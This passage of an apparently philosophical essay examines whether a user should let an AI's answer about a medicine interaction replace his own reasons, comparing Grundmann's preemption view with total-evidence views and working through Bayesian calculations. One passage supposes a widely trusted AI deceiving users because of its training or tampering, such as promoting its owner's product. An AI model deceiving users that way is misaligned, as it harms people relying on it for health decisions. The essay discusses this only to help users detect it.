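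She must also have no reason to believe the expert is relying on anything from outside the expert's domain. Grundmann defines domains by method rather than by subject. An astronomer can predict a comet's return much better than I can, but once it is in the night sky, I can see it just as well. An AI might be far better than the man at working out which medicines interact badly, but no better at telling which tablets his mother took this morning.

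And she must have no reason to believe that the evidence allows more than one rational answer. Philosophers called permissivists think it sometimes does. A handful of small studies, for example, may not support one exact credence. If the research on these medicines allowed any credence between 0.9 and 0.97, the man could rationally differ slightly from the AI's 0.95. Grundmann assumes by default that there is only one rational response, so the man would need some positive reason to think that his case is an exception.

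Grundmann considers such exceptions atypical. That seems right for Sara, who has no special evidence about simultaneity. It is less clear when people ask an AI about someone they live with, because they often know things that the AI can't learn unless they tell it.

*Facing Epistemic Authorities* gives a longer version of the argument, beginning with Bryan, who is brilliant at mental arithmetic. Asked to add 175,998 and 22,453, he answers 198,451 within seconds. Grundmann asks whether you should use your own mental calculation to help determine the answer. If you get the same result, he argues, it makes no difference. If you get a different result, you have probably made a mistake. Since your calculation is either irrelevant or probably wrong, you can't rationally use it.

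The part about disagreement is convincing, but the part about agreement is not. Two people who add these numbers separately and slip up are unlikely to get the same wrong total, so if you also get 198,451, you should be surer that Bryan is right. The effect is smaller in the running example because there are only two possible answers, but the AI is right on 665 of the 680 questions on which the man agrees with it, or about 98%. If judgements are credences, as the first premise of Grundmann's short argument seems to require, Grundmann has to say that it is also irrational to become surer when Bryan agrees with you. That is much harder to believe than the claim that you should distrust yourself when Bryan disagrees.

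### Preemption as undercutting defeat

Even if it would be irrational for the man to use his own reasons, we may wonder how an AI's answer could cancel them, since we normally add new evidence to the evidence we already have. Lackey objects that the idea of reasons that replace other reasons is obscure. Grundmann replies that we already accept such reasons, because undercutting defeaters work in the same way.

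In an abstract for a workshop in Innsbruck, Constantin and Grundmann explain how an authority produces an undercutting defeater. When I learn what an authority believes, I get a reason to believe the same thing and a reason to think that the authority reached that belief by evaluating my evidence better than I did. If my evaluation leads to a different conclusion, I have probably misjudged what my evidence supports. The authority's belief then works like the foreman's remark about the red lamp. Constantin and Grundmann call this "full undercutting defeat" and conclude that I should no longer rely directly on my evidence.

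Defenders of the total evidence view can explain the lamp case without saying that any reason has been replaced. On their view, the widgets' looking red supports their being red, but their looking red under a red lamp does not. Grundmann accepts this, so he uses a harder case. Judith does a calculation perfectly, then learns that she has probably taken a drug that makes people miscalculate. It seems that she should stop being confident of her result. Yet her evidence is the sum itself, which still entails the right answer when information about the drug is added. Grundmann infers that this information stops her from using her evidence rather than adding to it.

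Philosophers call this higher-order evidence, meaning evidence about how well someone has handled their other evidence. Grundmann counts an expert's disagreement as higher-order evidence too. If he is right, preemption follows from a principle people already accept when they stop trusting their arithmetic after a few drinks.

It also explains why preempted reasons have no weight, rather than very little. If the man's leaflets kept even a little weight, enough similar leaflets might outweigh the AI's answer. Undercut evidence doesn't add up this way. Grundmann describes a museum visitor who sees a red object and then learns that it is white and lit by a red light. Hearing that more than a hundred other visitors also saw it as red gives her no more reason to think that it is. Similarly, if the AI's answer fully undercuts the man's reading, he gains nothing by finding another ten leaflets of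 a kind that the AI has already considered. He also can't use the leaflets as evidence that the AI made a mistake.

One could dispute Grundmann's assumption that if I have good reason to think my use of some evidence is irrational, then it is irrational for me to use it. He says in *Facing Epistemic Authorities* that this assumption is controversial and that he doesn't fully defend it there. Maria Lasonen-Aarnio and Brian Weatherson reject it. In their support, one could argue that Judith's calculation still gives her excellent grounds for her answer, even if she'd be wise to check it.

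The other is the step from undercutting to zero weight. In a footnote to *Preemptive Authority*, Grundmann accepts that undercutting can be a matter of degree. If a layperson has only weak evidence that somebody is an expert, he says, that person's judgement gives her at best a partial defeater, and her own reasons keep some weight. He thinks evidence of expertise is usually strong enough for a full defeater. But strong evidence that an AI is right 95% of the time is also evidence that it is wrong 5% of the time. Under the lamp, a widget would look red whatever its colour. The AI's disagreement shows only that the man has probably misread something, not that he would have reached the same conclusion whatever the truth was.

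### How much an authority replaces

Preemptionists disagree about which reasons an authority replaces. Zagzebski holds that it replaces all those relevant to the belief. She can say this because she distinguishes theoretical reasons from deliberative ones. Theoretical reasons are what people usually call evidence, and anybody can consider them. Deliberative reasons are first-personal, and they include my trust in my own faculties and in someone else's. She holds that the two kinds cannot be added together, so trusting an authority is not the same as gaining another piece of evidence.

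Grundmann's version covers only domain-specific reasons. If ten other good AI systems told the man that the medicines were safe together, Zagzebski's wording seems to require him to replace that evidence, as a reason relevant to his belief. Grundmann would let him use it, because it shows how good judges of medicines have answered and comes from outside the AI's own way of judging. That seems the better result, since a rule for getting the most from good advice shouldn't make a person ignore other good advice.

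Keren accepts preemption but rejects the track record argument for it, and argues instead from the nature of trust. If I trust a babysitter, I see her trustworthiness as a reason not to install cameras throughout the house. Similarly, if I trust someone to tell me the truth, I have a reason not to weigh all the other evidence just as a precaution. Keren supports this by looking at when people can fairly criticise one another. Suppose Trevor tells us to trust him, and we believe him without considering the other evidence. He can't then complain that we should have considered it. But if Esther only gives us some very good evidence, and we form our belief on that alone, she could fairly say that we were right but should have looked at the rest first.

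Keren thinks that trustworthy people in general give us preemptive reasons, and that authorities differ in that it would be irresponsible not to follow them. He also thinks that being more reliable than we are isn't enough to make someone an authority. His example is Al, who is hopeless on some subject and knows that Sue, a second-year student, is slightly less hopeless. Al may do best by copying her, but he isn't justified in believing what she says. He would need reason to think that she has good reasons for her belief.

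This may be a correct account of trust between people, but it is less helpful to someone using an AI. The man can rely on a thermometer while checking it against another one, and he wrongs no one by doing so. If he checks the AI's answers in the same way, he may not trust the AI in Keren's sense, but it doesn't follow that he ought to trust it in that sense.

On weaker forms of preemptionism, an authority replaces only some of a person's reasons. Rico Hauswald criticised weak preemptionism in 2020. One possible version would replace the man's reasons when they conflict with the AI's answer but let him add them when they support it. This would make him overconfident, despite the appeal of keeping good reasons for true answers. He would raise his credence to about 0.98 on the 680 agreements and keep it at 0.95 on the 320 disagreements. He would then expect to be right on about 969 of the thousand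 questions, but he would be right on only 950, which is the total he would expect if he stayed at 0.95 throughout.

The fullest defence of preemption is now Grundmann's open access book *Expert Authority and the Limits of Critical Thinking* (2026). According to the publisher, it develops the explanation in terms of higher-order defeat, answers the ten most common challenges to the preemption view, gives a short history of epistemic authority and tries to show how deferring to experts fits with thinking for oneself. According to the abstract on PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, expert testimony "partly" preempts laypeople's critical reasoning, which fits the limits that Grundmann set in 2021. The publisher lists applications to the role of experts in politics, expert communication, conspiracy thinking and democracy, but not to AI.

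Lange applies the view to AI, under the name AI Preemptionism, but goes on to reject it. He sees why people might find it even more appealing than deferring to human experts, since some AI systems give more consistent answers and don't get tired. But those advantages affect how reliable the AI is, which the 95% figure already takes into account. He also finds preemption especially compelling for people who have no reasons of their own. But these people have nothing to replace, so the total evidence view gives them the same advice.

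### If the premises hold for an AI

Suppose all of Grundmann's conditions hold for the man's question. He has told the AI everything he knows about his mother, including the rash. The AI has considered the leaflets and the research, the evidence supports only one credence, and the AI has most likely found it. Then he shouldn't go back to the leaflets and become a little less sure because they contain no warning. The AI has already taken the missing warning into account, and he would only be repeating that step less well. If he needs a yes-or-no answer, he should give the AI's, unless he has a good way of telling when it is wrong.

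It doesn't follow that he should ignore his disagreement with the AI. Constantin and Grundmann only ask a layperson to stop relying "directly" on her evidence. If the man thinks, "Someone who is right 70% of the time got a different answer," he is relying on his own record, which isn't the kind of reason the AI uses to judge medicines. To show that his credence should stay at exactly 0.95, a preemptionist needs to add that the man is no more likely to disagree with the AI when it is wrong than when it is right. That is false in the running example, where he disagrees with 30% of the AI's right answers and 70% of its wrong ones.

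## Keeping your own reasons in play: the case for total evidence

Critics of preemption think the man should consider his disagreement with the AI, because he disagrees more often when it is wrong than when it is right. Some think he could even beat the AI's score of 950 by choosing carefully when to reject its answers. Others object to what preemption does to his reasons, whatever his score.

### Overriding the authority in selected cases

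In *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, Lackey (2018) discusses an experiment that Zagzebski uses to support the track record argument. People and rats had to predict whether a green or a red light would flash, and green flashed 75% of the time. The rats always chose green, so they were right 75% of the time. The people chose green about 75% of the time, which would have made them right only 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25) if they couldn't tell when red was coming. Zagzebski concludes that once we have identified an expert, we should always follow their advice.

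But a rat that could sometimes tell when red was coming would do even better. Lackey suggests three policies that she thinks would beat constant deference: following the authority unless you are certain it is wrong, unless you know it is wrong, or unless what it says is highly doubtful.

Grundmann's reply to the first policy was that laypeople's certainty is a poor guide to experts' mistakes. Suppose the man feels certain in 20 of the 35 disagreements in which he is right, and in 40 of the 285 in which he is wrong. His certainty is then evidence that he is right, because it is about four times as common when he is right. But if he overrides the AI whenever he feels certain, he gains 20 correct answers and loses 40, so his score falls from 950 to 930. Because he is wrong in about eight times as many disagreements as he is right, his certainty would have to be about eight times as common when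 he is right for him to break even.

So he shouldn't adopt the policy without evidence that his certainty is that good a sign. But he should take his certainty into account. In the 60 disagreements where he feels certain, the AI is right 40 times, so his credence in its answer should be about 0.67. He should still give the AI's answer, but with much less confidence than usual.

The second policy can't give him a false belief, since nobody can know something false, but it is hard to follow. Hexsel, in *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior*, points out that an expert's contrary belief would seem to defeat most of a layperson's claims to know better. And if the man can't tell knowing from being wrongly certain, he will follow the first policy while believing he is following the second.

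Whether a preemptionist can accept the third policy depends on why the man doubts the answer. If the AI has confused two medicines with similar names, he can notice that without knowing any pharmacology. If he doubts the answer only because the leaflets contain no warning, he is relying on the kind of reason preemptionists want him to set aside.

Hexsel also answers Lackey's suggestion that an authority's judgement might always outweigh our own reasons without replacing them. He accepts that this could give us the same yes-or-no belief as the authority, but asks how a reason could have some weight without changing a credence. This is a fair challenge to anyone who wants to match the authority's credence exactly, but a defender of total evidence doesn't have to want that. The man's credence in the AI's answer should match the AI's only if his own opinion adds nothing, and in the running example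 it adds something.

### Suspending judgement when you disagree

Keren's proposal is easier for the man to follow, because he doesn't have to work out when he is right and the AI is wrong. He only has to notice that they disagree, and suspend judgement. In the running example, he would then hold 680 beliefs, 665 true and 15 false. If he always followed the AI, he would hold 50 false beliefs.

By suspending judgement when they disagree, he gives up 285 true beliefs to avoid 35 false ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much he minds being wrong. Suppose he gains one point for a true belief, loses 20 for a false one and gets nothing for suspending judgement. He would score −50 by always believing the AI, 0 by never believing anything and 365 by believing the AI only when they agree. If he lost only two points for a false belief, he would do better to believe the AI every time. Always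 believing it and believing it only when they agree would score the same if he lost about eight points for a false belief.

Zagzebski replied that the authority can also suspend judgement, and that when it does, the man should too. But unless he tells the AI which questions he would answer differently, it can't suspend judgement on those 320 questions for him.

The demand for a reliable way to spot the AI's errors is therefore weaker here than it is against Lackey. Overriding the AI helps the man only if he has a sign that it is more likely wrong than right. He can benefit from suspending judgement as long as error is likely enough to worry him, and disagreement raises the AI's chance of being wrong from 5% to 11%. If he disagreed equally often with its right and wrong answers, suspending judgement when they disagreed would not help either. He would give up 19 true beliefs for every false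 one he avoided, just as he would by suspending judgement at random.

Keren sees another gap in Zagzebski's case. Zagzebski argues that we can't avoid trusting our own faculties, and that this commits us to trusting other people's too. But if I trust both, and trust the other person's more, I could simply give their judgement more weight rather than set my own reasoning aside. Zagzebski's main answer is the track record argument, which Keren thinks works for decisions, such as whether to sell shares, but not for beliefs.

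### Having reasons without using them

Suppose the man had already concluded from a warning in his leaflet that the medicines were unsafe together, and the AI then gave the same answer. On Zagzebski's view, his belief should now rest on the AI's answer alone.

The philosopher Katherine Dormandy objects that you lose justification if you have reasons for a belief but don base it on them. She relies on a standard distinction between having good reasons for a belief and holding the belief because of them. A juror may have heard conclusive evidence of guilt but believe the defendant guilty only because he dislikes the man's face. The juror has good reasons for his belief, but the belief is badly founded. Someone who follows Zagzebski is much better off than the juror, because an authority's judgement is a good reason. But if the leaflet is a good reason too, it seems perverse to stop relying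 on it just when an authority has confirmed the conclusion.

One reply is that the man would be double counting if the AI had already weighed the leaflet. This answers the objection about his present confidence, but a second reason can also make a belief more stable. If he later learns that the AI's developer faked its test results, he will still have the leaflet to support his belief.

A preemptionist can let the man fall back on the leaflet once the AI loses its authority, because nothing preempts the leaflet any longer. That helps only if he read the leaflet and remembers it. Lackey worries about people who rely on an authority for years, never collect any evidence of their own, and then discover that they were wrong to trust it. But this worry seems to support collecting and keeping evidence, which the man could do without letting it affect his credence today.

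Lackey also argues that belief on authority would be immune to later evidence. This is a serious problem for Zagzebski, who holds that trust in an authority and ordinary evidence can't be added together. It is less serious for Grundmann. On his view, the AI's answer wouldn't preempt a new study of the two medicines published next month, because the AI hadn't considered that study when it answered.

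### When you and the authority already agree

In *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding*, Jäger (2015) thinks the preemption thesis has its most troubling results when both parties agree, including when they lean the same way but are not equally confident.

Suppose the man's credence that the medicines are unsafe together is 0.9 and the AI's is 0.8. If he adopts the AI's credence, he becomes less sure of his conclusion because a better judge has told him that it is probably right. This may be correct, though it sounds absurd. If they both considered the same leaflets and studies, the AI's 0.8 is a sign that he overrated the strength of that evidence, and he should lower his credence.

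If his evidence and the AI's were entirely separate, he should raise his credence that the medicines are unsafe. Given even odds at the start, his evidence alone makes it 9 times as likely that they are unsafe as that they are safe, and the AI's alone makes it 4 times as likely. Together they make it 36 times as likely, a credence of about 0.97. Adopting the AI's credence of 0.8 would mean ignoring all of his own evidence.

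Grundmann can accept both results, because his version of preemption doesn't cover evidence that the man has reason to think the AI lacks. A harder case for him is when the man and the AI have read the same things but tend to make mistakes on different questions. Their agreement then makes it less likely that either is mistaken, even though the man has no new fact to report. Grundmann said of Bryan, the mental calculator, that a matching result makes no difference, but as we saw, that is hard to believe. Jäger's alternative also gives authorities the job of helping people understand what their reasons are worth.

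### The predatory expert

The objections so far concern honest advisers. In *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert*, Lackey (2021) raises experts who abuse their authority as a problem for both the original version of preemption and the newer, modified ones. One of her examples, in Hexsel's retelling, is an American gynaecologist who used his medical expertise to sexually assault thousands of patients over 30 years.

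During an appointment, a gynaecologist does something that worries his patient. She says so, and he assures her that the procedure is standard. He is far more reliable than she is about which gynaecological procedures are standard. Her reasons for doubting him are partly about gynaecology too, such as what she remembers of earlier examinations. If his word preempts those reasons, it seems that she must believe him, and she would then have to set aside her own judgement when she most needs it.

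Hexsel gives two replies. The first is that, on the version of preemption he defends, a layperson's reasons give way only when she finds out what the authority believes. The doctor is lying when he says the procedure is standard, so she hasn't found out what he believes, and nothing preempts her reasons.

Hexsel anticipates the complaint that this is a technicality. The patient can't tell whether she has learned the doctor's belief or heard a lie, so the rule doesn't help her decide what to think. Hexsel therefore considers a version of the rule that applies whenever she has good reason to think the doctor believes what he says. He argues that if the assault began before the doctor spoke, she already had plenty of reason to distrust his assurance. But this reply depends on the assault starting first, and a careful predator will give the assurance beforehand.

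The second reply deals with that case. The patient can reason that the doctor would call the procedure standard whether or not he was assaulting her, so his assurance is no evidence that he isn't. She can see this without medical knowledge, and Hexsel thinks that once she does, she can use her medical reasons again.

This is a good reply, but it concedes more than he suggests. A patient could reason the same way about any doctor, and most are honest. She should take the possibility of assault seriously because something about the examination seems wrong, and she may know that partly from her medical reasons. If she can use those reasons to judge whether the doctor is lying, she never completely set them aside, but if she can't, she may not suspect him in time.

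In a note to *Preemptive Authority*, Grundmann accepts that an expert may be lying, joking or taking bribes, but says that we need signs of this that are independent of the evidence the expert's judgement has undercut. In the widget case, vivid impressions of red are no sign that the foreman lied about the lamp. The patient would often have independent signs, such as the doctor refusing to let a nurse stay in the room. She is also a better judge than the doctor of what she feels, and Grundmann exempts knowledge of one's own experience from preemption. But she wouldn't always have enough of these signs, and it is hard to accept that her memory of normal examinations should count for nothing until she does.

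An AI that many people trust could do similar harm on a much larger scale if it deceived them, whether because of its training or because somebody had tampered with it. Following Hexsel's second reply, users can usefully ask whether the AI would give the same answer even if it were false. An AI that recommends a medicine sold by the AI's owner may well do so. A user can ask this question without knowing anything about medicines.

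Users might also detect the deception together even if none of them could alone. Suppose 100 people look into the same combination before they ask the AI, and each is right 70% of the time, with independent errors. About 30 of them will disagree with the AI if its answer is true, and about 70 if it is false. None of them should override the AI based on their own opinion alone, but anyone who counted the disagreements would have excellent evidence that something was wrong. Nobody can count the disagreements if people stop noting their own conclusions as soon as the AI answers.

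Counting wouldn't help Grundmann's museum visitors, because the red light misleads them all. It also wouldn't help the 100 people asking about medicines if they had all read the same outdated leaflet, but it could help if they tended to make different mistakes. A preemptionist might reply that anyone may use a count of people's answers because it isn't a pharmacological reason. But then it is hard to see why the man may not use his own answer as a count of one.

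### Lange's rule for deferring to AI

In *Making sense of epistemic authority*, Jarczewski (2025) asks what duties we would still have towards those who know more if we rejected preemption, given ordinary standards of evidence and the risk that authorities abuse their position. Lackey answers that we should always treat experts as advisers. Jurors, for example, hear experts for both sides and must then reach a verdict on all the evidence, and they aren't told that an expert's word settles it. She adds that an adviser should be able to answer questions. If an oncologist relies only on a colleague's word when telling a patient that he has pancreatic cancer, and can't say anything about his test results, something has gone wrong even if the diagnosis is correct.

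Lackey suggests that we can judge advisers partly by how well they explain things, even when we can't tell who is right. That is a risky way to choose an AI, since it may explain wrong answers very well. Lange puts more weight on demonstrated reliability. In his total evidence view, the output of an AI authority is a "contributory reason", which users add to their own reasons instead of replacing them. He also cites a formal model by Sofia Bokros to support views of this kind.

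Lange argues that AI strengthens the old objections to preemption, partly because a very good record can make an AI seem infallible. People do make this mistake, but switching to the total evidence view won't correct it. Someone who wrongly thinks the AI is never mistaken will give their own reasons no weight, even when they try to weigh everything. They need a better estimate of the AI's reliability.

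Another problem is that people can become trapped. Lackey objected that someone raised in a cult may sincerely judge its leaders reliable, because the cult taught them the beliefs they use to judge. Lange thinks AI systems could have a similar effect less visibly, by shaping what people see. He adds that these systems lack the signs of failure we notice in people, such as hesitation and self-doubt. This is truer of a program that labels scans than of a chatbot, which can express doubt and write out reasons, although these are not always a good guide to whether its answer is right. People can become trapped with either kind of system. If the man has learned most of what he knows about medicines from the AI, his agreement with it is hardly a second opinion. But then his own reasons can't get him out of the trap, and he needs evidence from somewhere else.

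He also worries about opacity. A doctor who defers to a colleague can usually reconstruct roughly how the colleague reached a diagnosis. If she defers to an AI that gives only an answer, Lange says, she abandons her own basis for judgement without gaining another. That overstates the loss, because the AI's record is a good basis for believing its answer. But she does lose a way of noticing mistakes. Without seeing which features of a scan the AI relied on, she can't tell whether it missed the one that worries her.

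Lange turns his view into a rule. The user withholds or reconsiders deference if any of four conditions holds:

- The question lies outside the domain in which people have validated the AI.
- Evidence suggests that the AI has a systematic bias or makes recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable authority, human or AI, disagrees with it.
- The user has independent reasons that the AI plausibly didn't consider.

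Otherwise, the user defers to the AI.

In the original example, none of these conditions clearly holds. People have tested the AI on questions like the man's, he knows of no bias, he hasn't asked anyone else, and the AI has probably considered what the leaflets say. So under this rule he defers, as a preemptionist would. This is surprising, because his own reasons are supposed to contribute on the total evidence view, and it makes the rule look very similar to Grundmann's restricted version of preemption.

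### Where Lange and Grundmann still disagree

The table sets Lange's four conditions beside the three restrictions that Grundmann places on preemption, and applies both views to the man's question.

| What the man has reason to believe | Lange | Grundmann |
|---|---|---|
| The question is outside the AI's domain | Withhold deference | The AI is not an authority here, so use your own reasons |
| The AI is biased or keeps making errors | Withhold deference | The same, if the evidence for this is independent of your own reasons about medicines |
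| A comparable authority disagrees | Withhold deference | Take the other authority's judgement into account |
| The AI lacked some of his evidence | Withhold or reconsider deference | Use that evidence, but not the evidence the AI considered |
| The AI relied on reasons from outside its domain | Defer, unless this amounts to bias | Use your own reasons |
| The evidence allows several credences | Defer | You may differ from the AI |
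| None of these | Defer | Replace your own reasons |

The two views differ over what can show that the AI keeps making errors. Suppose the man disagrees with the AI about five pairs of medicines in a row. If he is right 70% of the time and the AI 95%, they should disagree on 32% of questions, and five disagreements in a row should happen only about once in 300 runs. If the AI had become no better than a coin toss, five in a row would happen about once in 32 runs. Lange's second condition seems to let him treat the run of disagreements as a warning. Grundmann's view doesn't let him do this if the leaflets are his only grounds for thinking the AI wrong each time.

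Lange's advice seems better here, though the warning is ambiguous. Five disagreements in a row would be just as likely if the AI were working normally and the man were no better than chance on these medicines. He has reason to ask a pharmacist about one or two of the pairs, but not yet to trust himself over the AI.

They also differ over evidence the AI didn't have. If the man forgot to mention his mother's rash, Grundmann would let him combine the rash with the AI's answer while still leaving the leaflets out. Lange would have him reconsider whether to defer at all, either by telling the AI about the rash and asking again or by weighing his own reasoning against its conclusion. Asking again is fine, but if he does the weighing himself, Grundmann's advice is more careful, because the rash gives him no reason to count the leaflets a second time.

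When two authorities disagree, the man's own opinion can matter more than usual. Suppose a second AI, also right 95% of the time and with independent errors, says that the medicines are safe together. The two answers cancel out, and his own conclusion should then raise his credence that they are safe from 0.5 to 0.7. Lange's rule lets him use that conclusion. Grundmann's restrictions leave it unclear whether he may, because both systems judge the leaflets more reliably than he does, even though their answers together give him no guidance about the medicines.

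Grundmann, the preemptionist, is more permissive than Lange on one point. If the research supports any credence from 0.9 to 0.97 and the AI gives 0.95, Grundmann allows the man to settle on 0.91. None of Lange's conditions covers this case, so Lange's rule requires the man to defer.

The largest question is what "defer" means in the last row. Lange states his rule for someone deciding whether to believe a claim or its opposite. The man could follow it by accepting the AI's answer with a credence of 0.89, which would let his own opinion affect his credence. If he has to adopt the AI's credence of 0.95, his opinion has no effect, and in ordinary cases Lange's view gives the same credence as preemption.

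Lange's fourth condition could settle the matter, depending on how we read it. The AI has considered the leaflets, but not the fact that someone who is right 70% of the time read them and concluded that the medicines were safe together. If that fact counts as an independent reason, the condition holds whenever a user with a record like the man's forms an opinion before asking, and only people without an opinion simply defer. If it doesn't count, the man ignores information he has, and his credence stays at 0.95 on a set of questions where the AI is right only 89% of the time. The first reading fits the total evidence view much better, but people who think before asking would then rarely defer, and Lange gives no weights for combining the two opinions.

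## Calculating how far your own opinion should move the answer

Lange doesn't say how much weight the man's conclusion should get, but we can calculate it with Bayes' rule. The rule is a formula for updating a credence after learning something new, and it is easiest to use with odds. If the man's credence that the AI is right is 0.95, the odds are 19 to 1, because 0.95 is 19 times 0.05. After he checks whether his answer agrees with the AI's, he should multiply those odds by the probability of that result if the AI is right, divided by its probability if the AI is wrong.

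Suppose the man and the AI make independent errors. He then agrees with 70% of the AI's right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. Agreement is therefore 7/3 times as common when the AI is right as when it is wrong, so it raises the odds that the AI is right from 19 to 1 to about 44 to 1, a credence of 0.978. Disagreement is 3/7 times as common when the AI is right, so it lowers the odds to about 8.1 to 1, or 0.891. Counting cases in the thousand-question table gives the same results (665 out of 680 and 285 out of 320).

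Suppose the man concludes that the medicines are safe together and the AI answers that they aren't. If their errors are independent, his credence that they are unsafe should be 0.891. His reading should make him slightly less sure than someone who got the same answer without doing any research, whose credence should be 0.95.

He agrees with the AI 68% of the time and disagrees 32% of the time. The average of 0.978 and 0.891, weighted by those frequencies, is exactly 0.95. It has to be, because if he expected the comparison to lower his credence on average, he should already have lowered it.

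### When the difference matters

Whether the man agrees or disagrees with the AI, its answer is much more likely to be right than the opposite one, so he should give it on all thousand questions. His opinion changes only how confident he should be in that answer, which affects what he does only if the confidence he needs before acting is between 0.891 and 0.978.

When the leaflets worry him and the AI's answer is that the combination is safe, he is 95% sure it is safe if he sets his own reading aside and 89% sure if he uses Bayes' rule. If he needs to be at least 93% sure to skip the call to the pharmacist, he skips it in the first case and calls in the second. If he needed to be only 80% sure, he would skip the call either way, and if he needed to be 99% sure, he would always call.

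He benefits from using his own opinion only when the loss at stake is between about eight points, the break-even loss in the last section, and about 44 points. Above 44 points, he shouldn't act on the AI's answer even when he agrees with it.

We can also measure the benefit without referring to decisions, by using the Brier score. This is the squared distance between a credence and the truth, which counts as 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, so lower scores are better. Someone whose credence in the AI's answer is always 0.95 has an expected score of 0.95 × 0.05² + 0.05 × 0.95², or 0.0475. Someone who moves to 0.978 or 0.891 has an expected score of about 0.0458.

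That is a small gain. Before the man hears from the AI, his own reading improves his expected score from 0.25, the score for a credence of 0.5, to 0.21. Once he has the AI's answer, the same reading improves his expected score by about a twenty-fourth as much.

He could easily lose more than this by weighing the two opinions badly. Suppose he averages the credences, counting the AI's twice, as in Grundmann's example. He ends up at about 0.87 when they agree and 0.73 when they disagree, and his expected score is 0.062. That is worse than if he had ignored his own opinion, by about nine times what he could have gained by weighing it correctly. So preemption is a good approximation for someone who doesn't know how to do the calculation.

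### When your opinion adds nothing

Now suppose the man never opened the leaflets. His sister asked the same AI yesterday, and his opinion is the answer she remembers. The AI always gives the same answer to the same question, but she misremembers 27.8% of its answers, equally often whether they are right or wrong.

The man is still right 70% of the time. Of the AI's 950 right answers, his sister passes on about 686 correctly, and she accidentally turns about 14 of its 50 wrong answers into right ones. But he now disagrees with the AI 27.8% of the time both when it is right and when it is wrong, so his disagreement is no evidence that the AI is wrong. His credence in the AI's answer should stay at 0.95 whether or not he agrees with it.

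In the language of probability, the AI's answer *screens off* his opinion, which means that once you have the answer, his opinion makes no further difference to how likely the claim is. His sister's report is likewise useful only to someone who hasn't heard from the AI. In this case the preemption view is exactly right. The total evidence view gives the same credence, because weighing a report that adds no information leaves the credence unchanged.

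The man therefore can't work out what his opinion is worth from his record alone. He also needs to know how often he is right on the questions the AI gets wrong. In every row of this table, the AI gets 950 questions right and the man gets 700.

| AI's 50 mistakes on which the man is right | Questions on which they disagree | Credence in the AI's answer if they agree | Credence if they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
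| 35 (independent errors) | 320 | 0.978 | 0.891 |
| 25 | 300 | 0.964 | 0.917 |
| 14 (screened off) | 278 | 0.950 | 0.950 |
| 5 | 260 | 0.939 | 0.981 |

In the bottom row, disagreement should make him surer that the AI is right. This could happen if the AI's mistakes were mostly popular ones that he shares, such as a myth about grapefruit that appears on many websites. When he disagrees with the AI, the mistake is then probably his.

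If he knows both his own record and the AI's, he can find out which row he is in by counting how often they disagree. He doesn't have to check the many answers it would take to find even a few of the AI's mistakes. On yes-or-no questions, exactly one of them is right whenever they disagree. The AI gets 250 more questions right overall, so it must be right in 250 more of the disagreements than he is. If they disagree 320 times, the AI is right in 285 and he is right in 35. If they disagree 278 times, the AI is right in 264 and he is right in 14.

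This calculation needs accurate figures. The independent and screened-off rows differ by only 42 disagreements in a thousand, so a few dozen questions aren't enough to tell them apart. If the true gap between the records were 27 percentage points instead of 25, 320 disagreements would put his credence at 0.92 rather than 0.89. Most people will know only that their disagreement should put their credence somewhat below the AI's usual figure, or perhaps not below it at all.

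### Why the AI makes its mistakes

Whether the AI's answer screens off the man's depends partly on why the AI is wrong 5% of the time. Suppose it has considered everything the man has read, reports exactly the credence that this evidence supports, and is wrong only because the evidence is sometimes misleading. His conclusion then can't add anything, because it comes from the same evidence plus any mistakes he made. Grundmann's conditions describe this case, and the mathematics supports him here.

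But if the AI also makes mistakes, and the man tends to make his in different places, his conclusion is evidence about whether the AI made one. The AI's conclusion therefore screens off his only if they share all the evidence and either the AI used it perfectly or he tends to go wrong in the same places.

It also matters whether the AI reports a credence or only an answer. Suppose it judges the evidence perfectly and would give a credence of 0.99 on the 800 questions where the evidence is clear and 0.79 on the other 200. It would still be right 950 times. The man agrees with it on 75% of the clear questions and half of the unclear ones, and within each group he agrees equally often whether the AI is right or wrong. That makes him right on just under 70% of all the questions.

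If the AI answers only "yes" or "no", the user's agreement is a sign that the question was probably clear. His credence in the AI's answer should be about 0.96 when they agree and 0.92 when they disagree. If the AI also reports its credence, he should adopt that figure, either 0.99 or 0.79, and his own opinion adds nothing. So a user has more justification for setting his own reasons aside if the AI reports how sure it is, provided that somebody has tested its reported credences against how often its answers are correct.

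### When to override the AI

The man should override the AI only if he sees a sign that makes the AI more likely to be wrong than right. The sign's likelihood ratio is how many times more often it occurs when the AI is wrong than when the AI is right. This ratio must be greater than the odds that the AI is right, which are 19 to 1 for an AI that is right 95% of the time.

If the man's errors are independent of the AI's, his disagreement has a likelihood ratio of about 2.3 (70% divided by 30%), far below the 19 he needs. In the earlier example about certainty, he disagreed and felt certain on 20 of the AI's 50 mistakes and on 40 of its 950 right answers. Disagreeing with certainty therefore has a likelihood ratio of 9.5, half of what he needs, so the AI was still twice as likely to be right as wrong.

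The standard rises quickly as AI systems improve. This table keeps the man at 70% and the errors independent.

| AI's accuracy | Likelihood ratio needed to override | Credence in its answer if they agree | Credence if they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | more than 19 | 0.978 | 0.891 |
| 99% | more than 99 | 0.996 | 0.977 |
| 99.9% | more than 999 | 0.9996 | 0.998 |

If the AI is right 99.9% of the time, even a sign that accompanied all of its mistakes would indicate that it was probably wrong only if the sign appeared with fewer than one in 999 of its right answers. Someone would need to check thousands of answers to establish that a feeling of certainty, or any other sign, was that reliable.

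But these accuracies are averages, and both parties' confidence varies from case to case. Suppose the AI again gives a credence of 0.99 on 800 questions and 0.79 on the other 200, but its errors are now independent of the man's. He feels sure on half of the questions and gets 85% of those right. He gets 55% of the rest right, so he still averages 70%. On about 100 questions, the AI's credence will be 0.79 and he will feel sure. They will disagree on about 30 of these, and he will be right on about 18 and the AI on about 12. If he overrides the AI only on those 30 questions, he will get about 956 right, compared with 950 for the AI alone.

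A preemptionist can accept this, because on those hundred questions the man is the better judge and the AI isn't an authority for him. When errors are independent, overriding an adviser who is more reliable than you on that very question never improves your accuracy. The likelihood ratio of your disagreement is then the odds that you are right, so it can exceed the AI's odds only if you are more reliable. Overriding a better judge can improve your accuracy only if you are especially good at catching its particular mistakes, such as confusing two medicines with similar names.

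### Databases, analysts and gurus

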